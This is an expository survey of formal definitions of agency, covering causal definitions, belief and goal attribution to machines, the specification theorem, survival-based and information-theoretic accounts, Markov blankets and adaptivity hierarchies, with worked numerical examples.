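Developers usually freeze a language model's weights before releasing it, which might suggest that the model is no more an agent than the finished thermostat. But a model can change its behaviour in response to what it reads in its context, the text of the current session. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build a graded notion of agency on Kenton and colleagues' definition. It requires a system to act towards an objective, to represent how actions relate to outcomes, and to adapt when that relation changes. They distinguish several kinds of adaptation:

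| System | How it adapts |
|---|---|
| Thermostat | Not at all |
| Language model | Uses its context, with fixed parameters |
| Advanced robotic gripper | Updates the parameters of its policy |
| Human | Can also change how it learns |

Experiments that change a rule without warning show that language models can adapt in this way. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) describes a task in which the correct responses switched partway through. Accuracy fell to almost zero on the first trial after the switch. In some sessions, people and models then reversed their responses after a single error, even for items they had not yet seen under the new rule. In other sessions, both relearned the responses gradually.

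Models may also be worse at adapting to a new rule than at learning the first one. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) used a card-sorting game with a hidden rule that changes. All the models except DeepSeek found the first rule in fewer rounds than people did. But those models' errors came more often from sticking with a rule that no longer worked than from other causes.

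Whether this makes a model an agent under the causal definition depends on what counts as its policy. If the policy is a rule for responding to every possible history, it never changes, because the model's weights are frozen. A model that reverses its answers after an error is only following the part of the rule that covers histories that include that error. If the policy is instead the rule for the current round, given what happened in earlier rounds, the model does change it.

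An example in the appendix of Kenton and colleagues' paper supports the second reading. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler trying several slot machines, and its policy in one round depends on what it chose and won in the round before. Kenton and colleagues combine the rounds into one mechanised graph and find an agent, even though the algorithm's code stays the same. By the same reasoning, a language model with fixed weights should count as an agent if it learns from the results of its own actions within a conversation. The frozen policy on the icy grid fails because it carries no information from one trial to the next.

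The experimenter still has to decide where one trial ends and the next begins. A model that starts afresh in each conversation can adapt between trials if each round counts as a trial, but not if the whole conversation does. Leventov similarly objects that the paper assumes mechanisms stay fixed within a single interaction, although people and other reflective agents can change their policy after a single event. A model that reverses its behaviour after one error also changes its policy this way.

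The result also depends on how much of the system the experimenter tests. According to *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), some AI agents keep their weights frozen but store lessons from past attempts and later retrieve them into the context, while others update their weights from experience during use. An agent that stores lessons can adapt from one conversation to the next, even if the language model inside it can't do so on its own.

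*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) avoids the question of what is frozen by defining an agent as a map that gives a policy for every possible change in the environment. In its example, an AI that answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements learns, through its context or further training, that the wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". A capable agent will stop repeating the reading and estimate the wind from the other measurements. This definition is looser than Kenton and colleagues', since a map that gives the same policy for every change would also qualify, although it wouldn't count as robustly capable.

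How an agent adapts can also reveal what it has learned about the world. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) describes an algorithm that mixes two environments in different proportions and finds the mixture at which the agent's best decision changes. Suppose an experimenter tells an optimal mouse that the usual icy conditions hold with probability r, and that otherwise going left always leads to cheese and going right never does. In the usual conditions, going right raises the chance of cheese by 0.40, so the mouse should go right only if 0.40r > 1 − r, or r > 5/7. An experimenter who sees the mouse switch at 5/7 can calculate the 0.40 without knowing anything about the ice.

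### Choosing the variables

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that decisions and utilities exist only relative to the variables in the graph. They give the example of a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. The blueprint determines what the thermometer is like, which determines whether its readings are correct. Leaving out one of these variables changes the labels:

| Variables in the graph | Decision | Utility |
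|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
| Thermometer, correct reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

All three graphs describe the situation reasonably well. If a graph omits the blueprint, the production of a particular thermometer looks like the decision, and if it omits the reading, the thermometer looks like the goal. In the online discussion of Kenton and colleagues' summary, Kenton said he expected that merging variables would change the number of agents but not whether there were any, though he had no proof. In the paper, he and his colleagues write more cautiously that the level of detail may affect whether the method discovers agents.

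The result also depends on how the variables are divided into object-level variables and mechanisms. In the paper that introduced MEG, MacDermott and colleagues draw the same mouse problem once with mechanism variables and once without. The algorithm finds an agent only in the first graph, although the two are essentially the same causal model. Carey argues that the definition works well once somebody has divided the variables, but that nobody has a procedure for dividing up a physical system. Everitt agrees that the method relies on this division, but answers that repeated trials provide a natural one, as in the bandit example.

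*Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024) develops that answer by deriving the mechanised graph from a step-by-step model of how a system learns. A policy must settle before it counts as a decision rule, and it must start changing again if the environment changes. Someone who constantly changes their mind would therefore count as part of the environment. When two systems learn at the same time, the analyst can still choose whether to treat both policies as mechanisms or to treat one as an ordinary variable that keeps changing. With the second choice, there may be outcomes in which only the other system's policy settles, and the analyst then finds one agent rather than a possible two.

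The experiments would also take a long time to run. Kenton estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, as the number of pairs does. But to show that one variable has no effect on another, the basic procedure has to try every combination of values for all the rest. With 20 two-valued variables, that means 2¹⁸ (262,144) combinations for a single pair. According to the paper, faster methods exist if the experimenter makes further assumptions. Everitt considers the practical difficulty less important, because the main value of the definition is that someone could run the experiment in principle, which makes clear what a claim about agency means.

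## Showing that every system can be read as pursuing a goal

An observer who explains behaviour by a goal must also assume something about the system's beliefs. *Math for AI safety* gives the example of a pizza delivery drone. If its map mislabels a highway as the destination, it will set the pizza down in traffic. A drone with an accurate map and the goal of leaving pizzas on highways would do the same.

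Simon McGregor, Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and colleagues have studied how many such combinations of beliefs and goals a system allows. They ask which beliefs and goals someone could attribute to a thermostat or a drone without contradiction, leaving aside whether it is truly an agent. In their earlier papers they attribute beliefs to a system's internal states, while in the later ones they use only its behaviour.

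### Reading beliefs into internal states

*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) starts with a machine that has internal states and receives inputs. An update rule sets the probability of each next state based on the current state and the input. One example machine stores a whole number k, adds 1 to it when it receives the input "+" and subtracts 1 when it receives "−".

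To attribute beliefs to the machine, the observer has to supply two things. A *model* describes how some hidden feature of the world produces the inputs. An *interpretation map*, written ψ, assigns each internal state a probability distribution over that hidden feature, which represents what the machine believes in that state. For the counter, the observer might suppose that somebody is tossing one of two biased coins. Coin P gives "+" with probability 0.75, and coin N gives it with probability 0.25. In state k, the machine then believes that the coin is P with probability

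ψ(P | k) = 3^k / (1 + 3^k).

This is 50% in state 0, 75% in state 1 and 90% in state 2. (The formula printed in the paper gives the two coins probabilities that add up to only one half.)

The interpretation is consistent if the beliefs follow Bayes' rule whenever the state changes. If the machine can move from state y to state y′ on receiving input s, then

ψ(h | y′) = ψ(h | y) φ(s | h) / Σ_h′ ψ(h′ | y) φ(s | h′),

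where φ(s | h) is the probability of that input if the hidden feature is h. In state 1, for example, the counter is 75% confident in coin P. By Bayes' rule, another "+" should raise its confidence to 0.5625 / (0.5625 + 0.0625), or 90%, and this is the belief that the map assigns to state 2. The machine only adds 1 and never calculates a probability, but its attributed beliefs always change as they should.

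Many other interpretations are consistent. If the two coins give "+" with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the belief in state k becomes 9^k / (1 + 9^k), which is 98.8% in state 2. Nothing in the machine's dynamics favours one pair of coins over the other. Virgo and colleagues leave open whether a wider context, such as what the machine's designer had in mind, could settle the choice between interpretations.

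The true source of the inputs doesn't matter either, because a reasoner can have consistent beliefs that are wrong. If "+" and "−" alternate, the counter switches between 0 and 1, and its confidence in coin P between 50% and 75%. Under this interpretation, the counter assumes the inputs are independent tosses, so it never detects the pattern.

Bayes' rule also puts no limits on what a machine may believe after an input it considered impossible. Another of the paper's examples is a machine with three states: unsure between two hypotheses, certain of the first, and certain of the second. Each input reveals which hypothesis is true. If the machine is certain of the first and then receives the input that reveals the second, it can move to any state at random, and the interpretation is still consistent.

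Noise, however, can make it impossible to interpret a machine as learning. Suppose a machine has finitely many states and can jump from any state to any other on any input. All the states it might reach after an input must represent the same posterior belief, so every state represents the same belief. This is true however unlikely each jump is, even if its chance is one in a trillion. Real physical systems are noisy, so few are likely to pass such an exact test. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar conditions could be found for approximate reasoning, but they do not provide them.

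### Adding goals and actions

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, by Biehl and Virgo, extends the method to machines that act. It uses a *stochastic Moore machine*, which also has an output that depends only on its current internal state. The observer attributes a POMDP to the machine: a hidden state of the world, the effects of each action on that state, the inputs that result, and a reward. The interpretation is consistent if the machine updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, taking its own actions into account, and always outputs the optimal action given those beliefs.

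The machine never observes the rewards, and neither the rewards nor the hidden state need to exist outside the interpretation. Even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which it believes that it influences the world, though this covers only its beliefs, not whether its actions are optimal.

The paper's example uses a problem that E. J. Sondik solved in 1978. The world is in state 1 or state 2, and there are two possible actions:

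| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cost if the world is in state 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Cost if the world is in state 2 | −4 | −3 |
| Chance that state 1 is followed by state 1 | 20% | 50% |
| Chance that state 2 is followed by state 1 | 50% | 40% |
| Chance of input 1 if the new state is 1 | 20% | 90% |
| Chance of input 1 if the new state is 2 | 60% | 40% |

A negative cost is a gain. (The paper calls the first two rows rewards, but the solution makes sense only if they are costs.)

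The machine stores a number m between 0 and 1. It chooses action 1 if m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. A separate formula updates m for each combination of action and input. After action 2 and input 2, for example, the new value is

m′ = −1/5 − 12/(5m − 40).

The formula looks arbitrary until the observer interprets m as the machine's confidence that the world is in state 1. Suppose m is 0.5. After action 2, the world is in state 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.45. Input 2 has probability 0.1 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2, so by Bayes' rule the machine's confidence should fall to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.33) = 0.12. The formula also gives 0.12. The other formulas agree with Bayes' rule in the same way:

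| m | Action | m after input 1 | m after input 2 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.500 | 2 | 0.648 | 0.120 |
| 0.120 | 2 | 0.612 | 0.105 |
| 0.105 | 1 | 0.227 | 0.638 |

The actions fit the interpretation too. If only the immediate cost mattered, action 1 would be better whenever m was below 0.2. The optimal threshold is lower, partly because action 2 is then more likely to leave the world in state 2, where costs are lower.

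The example shows that some machines have such an interpretation, but Biehl and Virgo built this machine from Sondik's solution. Finding an interpretation for an unfamiliar machine would mean searching through possible POMDPs.

An observer can always easily interpret a deterministic machine so that it passes the test. The observer supposes that the world has a hidden state that always matches the machine's internal state, and attributes knowledge of this match to the machine. If the reward function rewards whatever the machine actually outputs, the attributed beliefs update correctly and every output is optimal. Looking inside the machine therefore doesn't remove the triviality problem.

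The definition also doesn't depend on how the machine came about. A policy that no longer changes after training can therefore count as an agent, although it generally doesn't under Kenton and colleagues' definition.

### Policies and teleo-environments

McGregor and colleagues consider only a system's behaviour, not its internal states. They imagine a theorist who knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, which is far more than anyone could learn from a recording of its behaviour.

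They represent this behaviour as a *transducer*, an object that gives a probability for each output. After producing an output and receiving an input, it turns into another transducer, which represents the rest of the system's behaviour. For example, a mouse at a junction might turn left with probability 0.8. After it has turned left and smelled cheese, a new transducer represents its behaviour from the next junction onward.

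A *teleo-environment* is a transducer that takes the system's actions as inputs and returns sensor readings and a signal that shows whether success occurred at that step. The system receives the readings but not the success signal. Its policy is optimal for the teleo-environment if no other policy is more likely to produce at least one success.

A teleo-environment combines beliefs about the world with a goal, and it need not resemble the system's actual world. McGregor and colleagues let a theorist attribute a teleo-environment to any system whose policy is optimal for that teleo-environment. The theorist could therefore attribute at least two to the pizza drone, one with the faulty map and the goal of reaching the customer, and one with the accurate map and the goal of reaching the highway.

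Every system has at least one permissible attribution, because every policy is optimal if success is impossible.

### The specification theorem

We can rule out this empty attribution by requiring the system's policy to be the *only* optimal one. McGregor and colleagues call such a policy specifiable, because anyone who knows the teleo-environment can then work out exactly what the system will do. They prove that a policy is specifiable if and only if it is deterministic.

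To show that every deterministic policy is specifiable, McGregor and colleagues construct a teleo-environment that tests whether a system follows a given policy. The sensor readings are random, so every situation can come up. Each step brings success with probability 3/4 until the system first departs from the policy, after which success is impossible. A system that follows the policy is certain to succeed eventually, since the chance of n steps without success is (1/4)^n. Any other system has some chance of departing from the policy before its first success, so its probability of succeeding is below 1.

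Suppose the policy is that of a thermostat, which heats after a cold reading and switches off after a hot one. A faulty heater starts the same way but never switches off, so it departs from the policy after the first hot reading. If hot and cold readings are equally likely, the chance that no success has occurred by the end of the step in which it departs is 1/28. The faulty heater therefore succeeds with probability 27/28, or 96.4%, while the thermostat is certain to succeed. In a teleo-environment built the same way for the faulty heater, the heater would beat the thermostat.

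The other half of the proof shows that a policy with any randomness cannot be the only optimal one. Such a policy is a mixture of other policies, and its probability of success is the weighted average of theirs, so at least one of them must do at least as well. Suppose a mouse turns left 80% of the time, and turning left succeeds with probability 0.9 and turning right with probability 0.4. The mouse succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, so it would do better by always turning left. If both directions were equally good, always turning left would do just as well as choosing at random.

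This half depends on comparing the system with every possible policy. McGregor and colleagues adapt the absent-minded driver puzzle to show what happens if the comparison is narrower. The driver wants to leave a motorway at the second exit, but all the exits look the same and the driver cannot remember passing any. A driver who turns off at each exit with probability p takes the second exit with probability (1 − p)p, which is highest, at 25%, when p is one half. Tossing a coin is therefore the only optimal policy among drivers without memory, even though it is random, but it is not optimal among all policies, because a driver who could count to two would always succeed.

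### Acting as if success has not yet come

A system's beliefs should change as it gathers evidence, so an attribution should still make sense after the system has acted. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, the policy that remains after one step is optimal for an updated teleo-environment. The update, which they call *value-laden filtering*, uses Bayes' rule to condition on the system's action and the reading it received. It also conditions on success not having occurred, even if it has.

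Their example has two environments, X and Y. At the first step, with probability 0.9, the agent succeeds and enters X. Otherwise it doesn't succeed and enters Y. The agent cannot tell which has happened. At the second step, action A brings success in X and action B brings success in Y. The agent's chances of succeeding at least once are:

| Second action | Success if in X (90%) | Success if in Y (10%) | Overall |
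|---|---|---|---:|
| A | Yes, at the first step | No | 90% |
| B | Yes, at the first step | Yes, at the second step | 100% |

The optimal agent chooses B, even though it is nine times as likely to be in X as in Y. In X it has already succeeded, so its action there doesn't matter. Value-laden filtering assumes that success has not yet occurred, which leaves only Y, where B is the right action.

An observer who inferred the agent's beliefs from its choice might therefore conclude that it was certain of being in Y. The observer could instead change the teleo-environment so that success can happen only once. After an ordinary Bayesian update, the agent then believes that it is probably in X, but it still chooses B because it has nothing left to gain in X. Both attributions fit the same behaviour. McGregor and colleagues show that an observer can always make this change for a policy that is optimal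 among all possible policies.

Neither kind of update is guaranteed to work for systems with limited abilities. A driver who updated after passing an exit would know to take the next one, but the absent-minded driver tosses a coin again.

### What the theorem rules out

McGregor and colleagues describe their result as, in a sense, a "no-go theorem". According to the theorem, specifiable systems, meaning those that are optimal for some task, are distinguished only by being deterministic, so an observer can't recognise them by any other feature of their behaviour. McGregor and colleagues present this as a challenge to the Bayesian test that Orseau and colleagues proposed.

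Specifiability would be a poor test of agency. A stone that could move but never does would pass, as would a thermostat wired backwards. A mouse that finds the cheese four times out of five would fail, because its policy is partly random.

The theorem doesn't show that all behavioural tests must be this bad. It shows that a suitable teleo-environment exists, but the one in the proof contains a complete copy of the system's policy, so Kosoy's penalty for complicated goals would leave the system with little or no credit. Orseau and colleagues' test also compares explanations, so it doesn't accept a system as an agent merely because some goal fits.

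McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework can show which attributions are consistent, but not which are better or more natural. They acknowledge that this leaves out a crucial part of Dennett's view, that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. They also doubt that it is ever much use to explain a real agent's behaviour by attributing to it the belief that it must do exactly what it does or fail. They suspect that limits on a system's memory and computation could help to rank attributions, but have only begun to study such limits.

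The theorem therefore means that we can't identify agents just by checking whether some combination of beliefs and goals fits a system's behaviour. A test that ranks the combinations can still work, but somebody has to justify the ranking. In their second paper, McGregor and colleagues go further and question whether anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents by behaviour even in principle. The theorem alone does not establish that this is impossible, because it doesn't account for how complicated the combinations are.

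The theorem also depends on the theorist's freedom to choose the system's beliefs. Inverse reinforcement learning usually takes the environment as known and infers only the goal. If a mouse always turns right, wherever the cheese is, and the environment is fixed, then no goal that concerns only whether the mouse gets the cheese makes this policy the only optimal one. But if the goal may also concern the mouse's own movements, the triviality problem returns. An observer who wants to avoid trivial results without ranking the attributions therefore has to restrict both the beliefs and the goals.

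### How much behaviour reveals when the goal is known

Bellot and colleagues impose both restrictions. In their medical example, the observer knows the AI's goal, and the AI correctly predicts the effects of treatments A and B on its original patients. The observer still cannot tell which treatment the AI will choose for new patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure constant.

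The data do limit what the AI can believe. In the example, 40% of the original patients already had the blood pressure that the drug produces. Treatment A helped all of them, and treatment B helped half. The other 60% had a different blood pressure, and the data do not show how they would respond if it changed. The AI may therefore believe that A would help anywhere from 40% to 100% of the new patients, and that B would help 20% to 80%. The advantage of A over B could be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 or as high as 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the observer cannot rule out either choice.

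If 80% of the original patients had already had that blood pressure, and the response rates had been the same, the AI would have to believe that A helps at least 80% of the new patients and B at most 60%, so an observer could be sure that it would choose A.

Bellot and colleagues also calculate how the limits widen in the original example when the observer can assume less:

| What the observer assumes | Advantage of A over B |
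|---|---:|
| Known goal, exact predictions in the original environment | −0.40 to 0.80 |
| Known goal, predictions off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| The AI's own goal counts at least 90% of good results as successes | −0.64 to 0.82 |
| No known relation between the AI's goal and good results | −1 to 1 |

The last range includes every possible value, so the data don't help predict which treatment the AI will choose. Observing the AI in several environments can narrow the range, and so can assuming more about how blood pressure and other factors affect the disease. But if the AI learns only that something about its patients has changed, and not how, the range is again −1 to 1, regardless of the data and even if we know the AI's goal.

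Even in the original environment, behaviour does not reveal all of an AI's beliefs. Bellot and colleagues ask whether an AI believes that a decision would have worked out equally well for the same person in a different group, such as another gender. The data are always consistent with a difference of zero, and also with a difference of at least one half in some direction. No behaviour can therefore prove that the AI believes its decision is unfair, or that it believes its decision is close to fair. An observer can learn somewhat more about harm, because the success rates of two decisions limit how many people the AI can believe would have been better off with the other decision.

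## Finding goals and boundaries in the system itself

An observer who is free to choose a system's beliefs and goals can attribute a goal even to a stone. On one view in biology and the philosophy of mind, an observer doesn't have this freedom with living things. A bacterium has to keep taking in food and repairing its membrane, or it falls apart. So swimming towards sugar is a success for it and swimming towards poison is a failure, whatever an observer thinks. A thermostat lasts equally long in a cold room and a comfortable one, so its target temperature matters only to the people in the room.

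### Three conditions for agency

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions for agency. The system must define its own boundary, be an active source of its interaction with its surroundings, and regulate that interaction by a norm of its own.

Gas in a bottle has no boundary of its own, because the bottle sets its limits. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody uses them together. But a cell's chemical reactions produce the membrane that holds them together. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that some systems must define their own boundaries in this way. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer, also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end. At most, this argument shows that some boundaries don't depend on observers, without identifying which ones.

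It is harder to say what makes a system the source of an interaction. Counting energy fails for a gliding bird, which lets the wind do most of the work. Statistical measures of influence can hardly tell a person who dives off a cliff from one who falls, since gravity governs both bodies almost all the way down. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look for a system that changes the terms of the interaction. S is the state of the system, E is the state of its surroundings, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other:

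dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q.

The first two equations treat the system and its surroundings alike. The third holds only for some interval T, during which the system alters some of the conditions. A diver's leg muscles, for example, end the body's contact with the ground and leave it in free fall.

The norm is what separates an action from a tremor. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from the person's own body, but they don't serve any norm. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

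| Case | Own boundary | Source of the interaction | Own norm | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell taking in water by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

They trace all three conditions to one kind of organisation, a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down without the others. The network is an agent if it adjusts its exchanges with its surroundings in ways that help maintain some of those processes. The definition doesn't require life, since habits or patterns of brain activity might also sustain themselves in this way. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*,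 traces this kind of organisation from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy.

The survival-based view gives a reason to prefer one attribution of goals over its rivals. If a bacterium swims into poison, its behaviour fits the goal of reaching the poison. On this view, however, that goal is the theorist's and not the bacterium's, because pursuing it destroys the organisation that makes the bacterium an individual. Yet a salmon seems to have a goal when it swims upstream to spawn and die. Barandiaran and colleagues can accommodate such cases by allowing norms that come from something other than bodily survival, but somebody then has to decide which self-sustaining process supplies the norm.

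### Scrambling what a system knows

*Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) makes the idea of a survival-based norm calculable. It defines *semantic information* as the information a system has about its surroundings that is causally necessary for it to go on existing.

The scientist divides the world into a system X and an environment Y, chooses a starting distribution p(x, y), and lets both run until time τ. The system's *viability* is the negative of its entropy at that time:

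V = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Entropy is high when a system could be in many different arrangements. Very few arrangements of a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium, so a bacterium with high entropy is unlikely to be alive. The scientist then repeats the run from the distribution p(x)p(y), which keeps the same systems and environments but removes the correlation between them. The value of the information is how much less viable the system is in this run than in the original one.

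Swapping rocks between fields hardly changes how many of them crumble within a year. A hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air is about as likely to last another hour. But birds that remember where they hid food will die more often if somebody moves them to a different forest. The birds' information therefore has high value, while the rocks' and hurricane's information has almost none.

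To find out *which* information matters, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble it partially. They look for the partial scrambling that removes the most information without changing viability. The information that remains is the semantic information.

In their worked example, an agent starts in the middle of five squares in a row. Food is equally likely to be in any of them, and the agent knows where it is. The agent walks towards the food and eats once it is at most one square away. It therefore stores log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits about the food. If the food is in one of the middle three squares, the agent can eat without moving, so it doesn't need to know which of the three it is. It only needs to distinguish "far left", "near" and "far right", which have probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. This takes

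2 × 0.2 × log₂ 5 + 0.6 × log₂(5/3) = 1.37 bits.

The other 0.95 bits are meaningless for survival. If all the information is scrambled, the agent heads for a random square. It then misses food at one end of the row three times out of five, and starves in 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of runs. Because the starved state covers an enormous number of arrangements, this raises the agent's entropy by about 22.1 bits.

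These results depend on the starting distribution. The same agent, with the same rule for finding food, gives different results if the food can appear in fewer places:

| Possible places for the food | Stored (bits) | Needed for survival (bits) |
|---|---:|---:|
| All five squares | 2.32 | 1.37 |
| Middle three squares | 1.58 | 0 |
| Two end squares | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A system with a large amount of semantic information doesn't necessarily act in its own interest. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it also has information that affects its survival, but the value of that information is negative. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that the more semantic information a system has, the more of an autonomous agent it is. They leave open whether to use the amount, the value or some other measure of that information, and the mutant would score differently on each.

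They also acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function. They defend their choice on the grounds that it applies to any physical system and that an agent has to keep existing to achieve almost any other goal. But low entropy is an imperfect stand-in for survival. A human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a human who turned into a rhinoceros might lose no viability by this measure.

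### Looking for the agent's edges

Kolchinsky and Wolpert need to know where the system ends before they can scramble anything. Alex Flint's *The Ground of Optimization* (2020) avoids having to draw that boundary by looking at the system and its surroundings together. Flint defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move from a large set of starting configurations towards a much smaller target set, even if something disturbs it along the way. A heated room qualifies because its temperature returns to the target after somebody opens and closes a window. A capped bottle keeps its water inside but doesn't qualify, because the water won't go back if someone pours it out.

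A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also qualifies, although nothing in the valley looks like an agent. Flint therefore adds questions, such as whether a separate part does the optimising and whether a small change to the system would redirect it to another target. The thermostat meets both conditions, because turning its dial changes the target for the whole room. But the definition covers the thermostat, heater and room as one system without identifying which part is the agent, and someone still has to choose the target set and the disturbances.

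Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, starts with the boundary and leaves goals for later. Biehl considers simple universes, such as the Game of Life, in which the same laws apply everywhere, and asks what distinguishes a region that contains an agent. The answer begins with *entities*, patterns across space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. For any way of dividing a pattern into parts, Biehl calculates

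log₂ [ p(whole pattern) / product of p(each part) ].

The pattern's score is the lowest value over all possible divisions, and the pattern is an entity if this is above zero.

If a single cell is black or white with equal probability and never changes colour, the pattern "black at steps 1, 2 and 3" has probability 1/2. Dividing it into step 1 and steps 2–3 gives two parts that each have probability 1/2, so the value is log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit. Dividing it into three steps gives 2 bits. The lowest value is 1 bit, which is above zero, so the pattern is an entity. If the pattern also includes a second, independent cell, dividing it between the two cells gives log₂(0.25/0.25) = 0, so the two cells together are not an entity.

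Scoring the whole pattern at once helps when things collide, because Biehl's entities already extend through time. A method that picks out structures at each moment separately also needs a way to match the structures after a collision with those before it. But Biehl's calculation is infeasible for large systems without approximation, and Biehl applied it only to very small ones. The score also depends on the starting probabilities. If the single cell is certain to start black, every probability is 1 and the score is zero, so the cell no longer counts as an entity, even though it behaves as before. Soap bubbles are entities too, so distinguishing agents from them requires a further criterion, and Biehl doesn't define what it means to pursue a goal.

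### Markov blankets

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others draw the boundary with a statistical tool called a Markov blanket. The blanket of a set of variables is a second set of variables. Anyone who knows the state of the blanket can learn nothing more about the variables inside it from those outside. In a causal graph without cycles, the blanket consists of the direct causes of the variables inside, their direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. For an organism, the blanket would contain the sensory states through which the world affects it and the active states through which it affects the world. Friston's free-energy principle describes the organism as acting to keep itself in the states it expects to be in.

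Blankets are too common to identify agents. In a row of falling dominoes, the third domino's blanket consists of the second and the fourth. The third domino is not an agent, even though one could call the second its senses and the fourth its means of action. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) makes a similar point about pendulums, candles and power grids, which may all fit the kind of statistical description that the free-energy principle uses.

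They also take up an objection from the philosopher Kathryn Nave. A cell builds and repairs its membrane, but a blanket is a feature of somebody's model of the cell, so it can't explain why the membrane exists or why keeping it intact matters to the cell. López-Díaz and Gershenson therefore have the scientist first identify a system that maintains itself. The scientist may then use blankets to describe how the system's parts depend on one another, but no longer uses them to find the agent. Biehl adds that Friston's version, at least as originally formulated, has trouble tracking an entity's identity through time.

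### Systems that change their own rules

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, propose a way to rule systems out. They sort systems by how they turn inputs into outputs:

| Class | How it responds | Simulated example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Reacts to the current input, without memory | Thermostatic switch |
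| II | Has memory, but follows a fixed rule | Memristor, a component whose resistance depends on past current |
| III | Changes its rule in response to its own activity | Memristor that adjusts its own sensitivity |

Only systems in Class III can be agents, though being in that class isn't enough.

In the simulations, the researchers fed each device a regular wave and plotted output against input. The switch traced two straight lines. The ordinary memristor traced a loop, because its output depended on earlier inputs, and it repeated the same loop every time. The adaptive memristor's loop slowly drifted as its response to the same input changed. To track these changes, they estimated each device's sensitivity over windows of about four seconds. They explain that a shorter window would give noisy estimates and a longer one could average out the adaptation.

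The difference between having memory and changing a rule is less clear than it looks in the plots. The adaptive memristor adjusts two quantities, the strength and the offset of its input, according to equations that never change. If those two quantities count as part of its memory, the device follows a fixed rule and falls into Class II. The same reasoning applies to every Class III system as formally defined, because a fixed rule also governs how the system's rule changes. The paper's own examples are hard to sort as well. It puts on/off thermostats in Class I and bang-bang thermostats in Class II, though these are two names for much the same device. The simulated "thermostat" switches on and off at regular intervals, regardless of temperature.

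López-Díaz and Gershenson add a different requirement, *anticipation*. On their account, a self-maintaining system may do no more than recover from disturbances, but an agent also adjusts its behaviour to what may happen later, using an internal organisation that it produces and revises itself. They don't expect polymer vesicles that grow and reproduce in the laboratory to meet this requirement, even though the vesicles maintain a kind of order.

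They propose several indices to test the account. One measures how far a system makes its own *interpreters*, the parts that turn a signal into a response. A cell that relies on four equally important receptors and makes three of them itself scores 0.75. A thermostat scores zero because a factory made its sensor. Another index measures anticipation. The experimenter first checks whether internal variables improve predictions beyond what the present surroundings allow, then disrupts those variables and checks whether this reduces the system's ability to keep itself viable more than a control disruption that does equal general damage. The second step matters because an internal variable could predict behaviour without causing it.

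López-Díaz and Gershenson have not measured the anticipation index in any system. They give only expected results, such as that internal oscillations in the slime mould *Physarum* may guide its movements beyond what current stimuli explain. In their test for self-maintenance, the experimenter first declares a boundary, a spatial scale and a time window, and they say that any result is relative to those choices. They recommend repeating the test with other plausible boundaries and timescales. If the results agreed, that would be good evidence that they aren't an artefact of one choice.

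### Choices that remain

In an earlier paper, *Apparent actions and apparent goal-directedness*, Biehl and Polani (2015) deliberately kept the observer in the definition. They say that an *apparent action* occurs when an observer sees the same thing twice, with the same memory both times, and something different follows. A ball thrown upwards passes each height twice, once rising and once falling, so it seems to act to an observer without memory. An observer who remembers the previous position can tell which way the ball is moving, and the apparent action disappears. They measure apparent goal-directedness by how far a compression program can shorten the record of observations, so the ball still scores highly on this measure.

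The survival-based accounts remove this dependence on what the observer remembers. A bird's chance of surviving the winter doesn't change with the memory of the person watching it. Kagan and colleagues want agency to be an objective feature of a system in this sense. They reject the view that agency depends on a frame of reference, held by David Abel and colleagues, who apply conditions much like Barandiaran's.

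But the scientist must still choose a timescale, a boundary and a starting distribution. For example, the birds' knowledge of their hidden food would have almost no value over one hour, because few birds would starve in that time, but their survival over a winter could depend on it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing the combination that gives the highest score. They leave this to future work, and the scientist would still have to choose the viability function and the score to maximise.

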